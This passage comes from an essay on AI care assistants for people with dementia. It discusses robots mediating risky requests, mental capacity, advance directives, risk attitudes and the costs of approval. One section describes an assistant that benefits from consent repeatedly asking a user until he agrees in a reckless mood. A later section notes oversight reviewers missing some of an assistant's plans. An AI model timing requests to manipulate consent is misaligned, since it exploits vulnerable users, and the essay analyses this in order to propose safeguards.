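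The robot's lasting objective is to protect Mohammed's health. It works out that his immediate aim is to relax, then tries to identify how he plans to do so. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke. It finds that this plan conflicts with his health, so it mediates by explaining why it won't fetch the bag and suggesting meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

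The nurse is a valuable part of the design, because a robot that can only obey or refuse has to settle every hard case alone. The robot also has to consider how it refuses, since a blunt answer could make Mohammed's depression worse. Paster and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that Mohammed may care more about smoking than about his health, and that the bag may hold a phone. They give no guidance for cases in which several people want different things, and they propose tests of the design but don't report any.

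Frank's robot could follow the whole procedure and still help him commit a burglary. It would recognise that he wants lock-picking lessons for the burglary, check whether the burglary conflicts with his health, and find that it doesn't. The robot would refuse, and so protect Jake, only if the lasting objectives it checks included other people's interests.

### Consent when memory comes and goes

Mohammed at least wants the same thing throughout the conversation. A person with dementia may understand a risk in the morning and be confused by evening, or agree to something one day and be horrified by it the next.

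Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity means being able to make a particular decision at a particular time. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Retaining it briefly can be enough, and an unwise choice doesn't by itself prove incapacity. Frank can therefore refuse a hike even if he forgets the conversation by lunch, though he may be unable to weigh a more complicated risk on the same day. He can't authorise the burglary in any case, because the jewels aren't his.

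An assistant that benefits when a user says yes has a reason to ask when he is most likely to agree. Suppose the burglar agrees to swim alone at night on one evening in five, when he is feeling reckless. If the assistant asks every evening for a week, the chance that he agrees at least once is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. If it may ask only twice, on separate good days, and needs a yes both times, the chance falls to 4%. A man with a settled wish to swim, who says yes nine times out of ten, would agree both times 81% of the time. Limiting the assistant to two requests and requiring a yes to both therefore separates a settled wish from a passing mood fairly well, with little downside.

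When dementia has permanently changed what someone wants, their earlier and current wishes may conflict. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her sandwiches, her music and her painting. Suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she had asked doctors not to treat any other serious illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin argued that they should respect that request. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He thought Margo's earlier view of her life as a whole still counted because she could no longer form a new one.

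The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 reply. She argued that many people don't plan their lives around such a view, and that those who sign a request like Margo's may know little about living with dementia and can't revise the request once they find out what it is like. Dresser thought carers should give much more weight to how the patient is doing now.

The retired burglar might have written a letter at 60, after his last prison sentence, asking his family never to let him near a lock again. At 75 he is happiest with one in his hands. Dworkin's argument favours following the letter, so the assistant should propose the walking group, while Dresser's favours the club. Dresser's argument seems stronger here, because the club does him good and at 60 he was probably worried about prison. If the letter had asked his family to keep him from robbing people, the assistant could respect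 it and still suggest the club.

Agnieszka Jaworska, another philosopher, argued in 1999 that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely enjoy them. Frank is proud of his craft and ashamed when he does it badly, so his present wishes are more than a taste for excitement. On this view, the assistant should ask him what matters to him and help him work out how to get it, because he finds planning hard.

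### Whose attitude to risk?

Two people can agree on all the facts and values and still choose differently. In Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Nate and Kate both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. They have a 50% chance of getting a table at the better one and are certain to get one at the other. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

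Averages do not show this difference. A coin toss that wins 10 points or loses 1 is worth 4.5 points on average. A toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001 has the same average, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two.

The night swim brought the burglar an expected 9.0 points, minus 1.0 for the one in 1,000 chance of drowning. Someone who is especially keen to avoid the worst outcome might multiply that loss by a number *w*:

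value of the swim = 9 − *w*

The club is worth 7.0, so the swim is better than the club if *w* is below 2 and worse if *w* is above 2. A retired burglar has probably had a low *w* all his life, while his son might set it at 5.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to decide whose attitude to risk an assistant should follow. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude, while the developer sets or limits the attitude of an *off-the-shelf tool*. They compare assistants with human representatives. A lawyer has to follow professional standards whatever the client wants, while a personal assistant mostly negotiates the terms with the employer.

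The proxy model seems right for risks that fall only on a competent user, since the life he is risking is his own. But a developer whose assistant advises many thousands of swimmers can expect some of them to drown, so it has its own reason to limit the risk in what the assistant proposes.

For risks to other people, the user's attitude shouldn't count at all. The old motorcycle racer may accept a high chance of a crash, but a cyclist he might hit hasn't accepted it. Dementia complicates the proxy model further, because some forms make people more impulsive. If an assistant estimated its user's *w* from his recent behaviour, the estimate might reflect a symptom. Comparing that behaviour with how he lived before would help, although a burglar's earlier life would also suggest a taste for risk.

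### What asking costs

Every request for approval takes time. If the bird lover's program has to wait two days for her daughter's permission to mention the herons, its total for the week falls from 14 points to 10. This delay happens only once if the permission lasts, but if the program needed permission again every morning, the birds would often have finished feeding before the daughter answered. Waiting is dangerous in an emergency, so an assistant that sees a swimmer in trouble should call for help without asking permission.

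Approval also requires surveillance. To judge his father's evening walks, Hunter would need to know where Frank goes and whom he meets, including the librarian he is courting. Leineweber and colleagues found frequent concern about robots that collect and pass on health data. They also found the argument that a robot may intrude less than a human carer because it has no personal interest in what it sees. A robot that reports everything to the family loses that advantage.

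It makes sense to require more approval when more can go wrong. The strategies involving the herons and the lock-picking club could need only the user's agreement. The night swim could need his agreement on two good days. A plan that involves other people's homes or property could go to an outside reviewer, perhaps a care worker with no stake in how often Hunter has to visit. The reviewer would see the plan but not Frank's diary.

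The reviewer would then see the alarm exercise weeks before any burglary, but probably not the lawful feud with Jake. The feud consists of walks, meetings and letters to the council, so someone would have to read the old man's letters to detect it.
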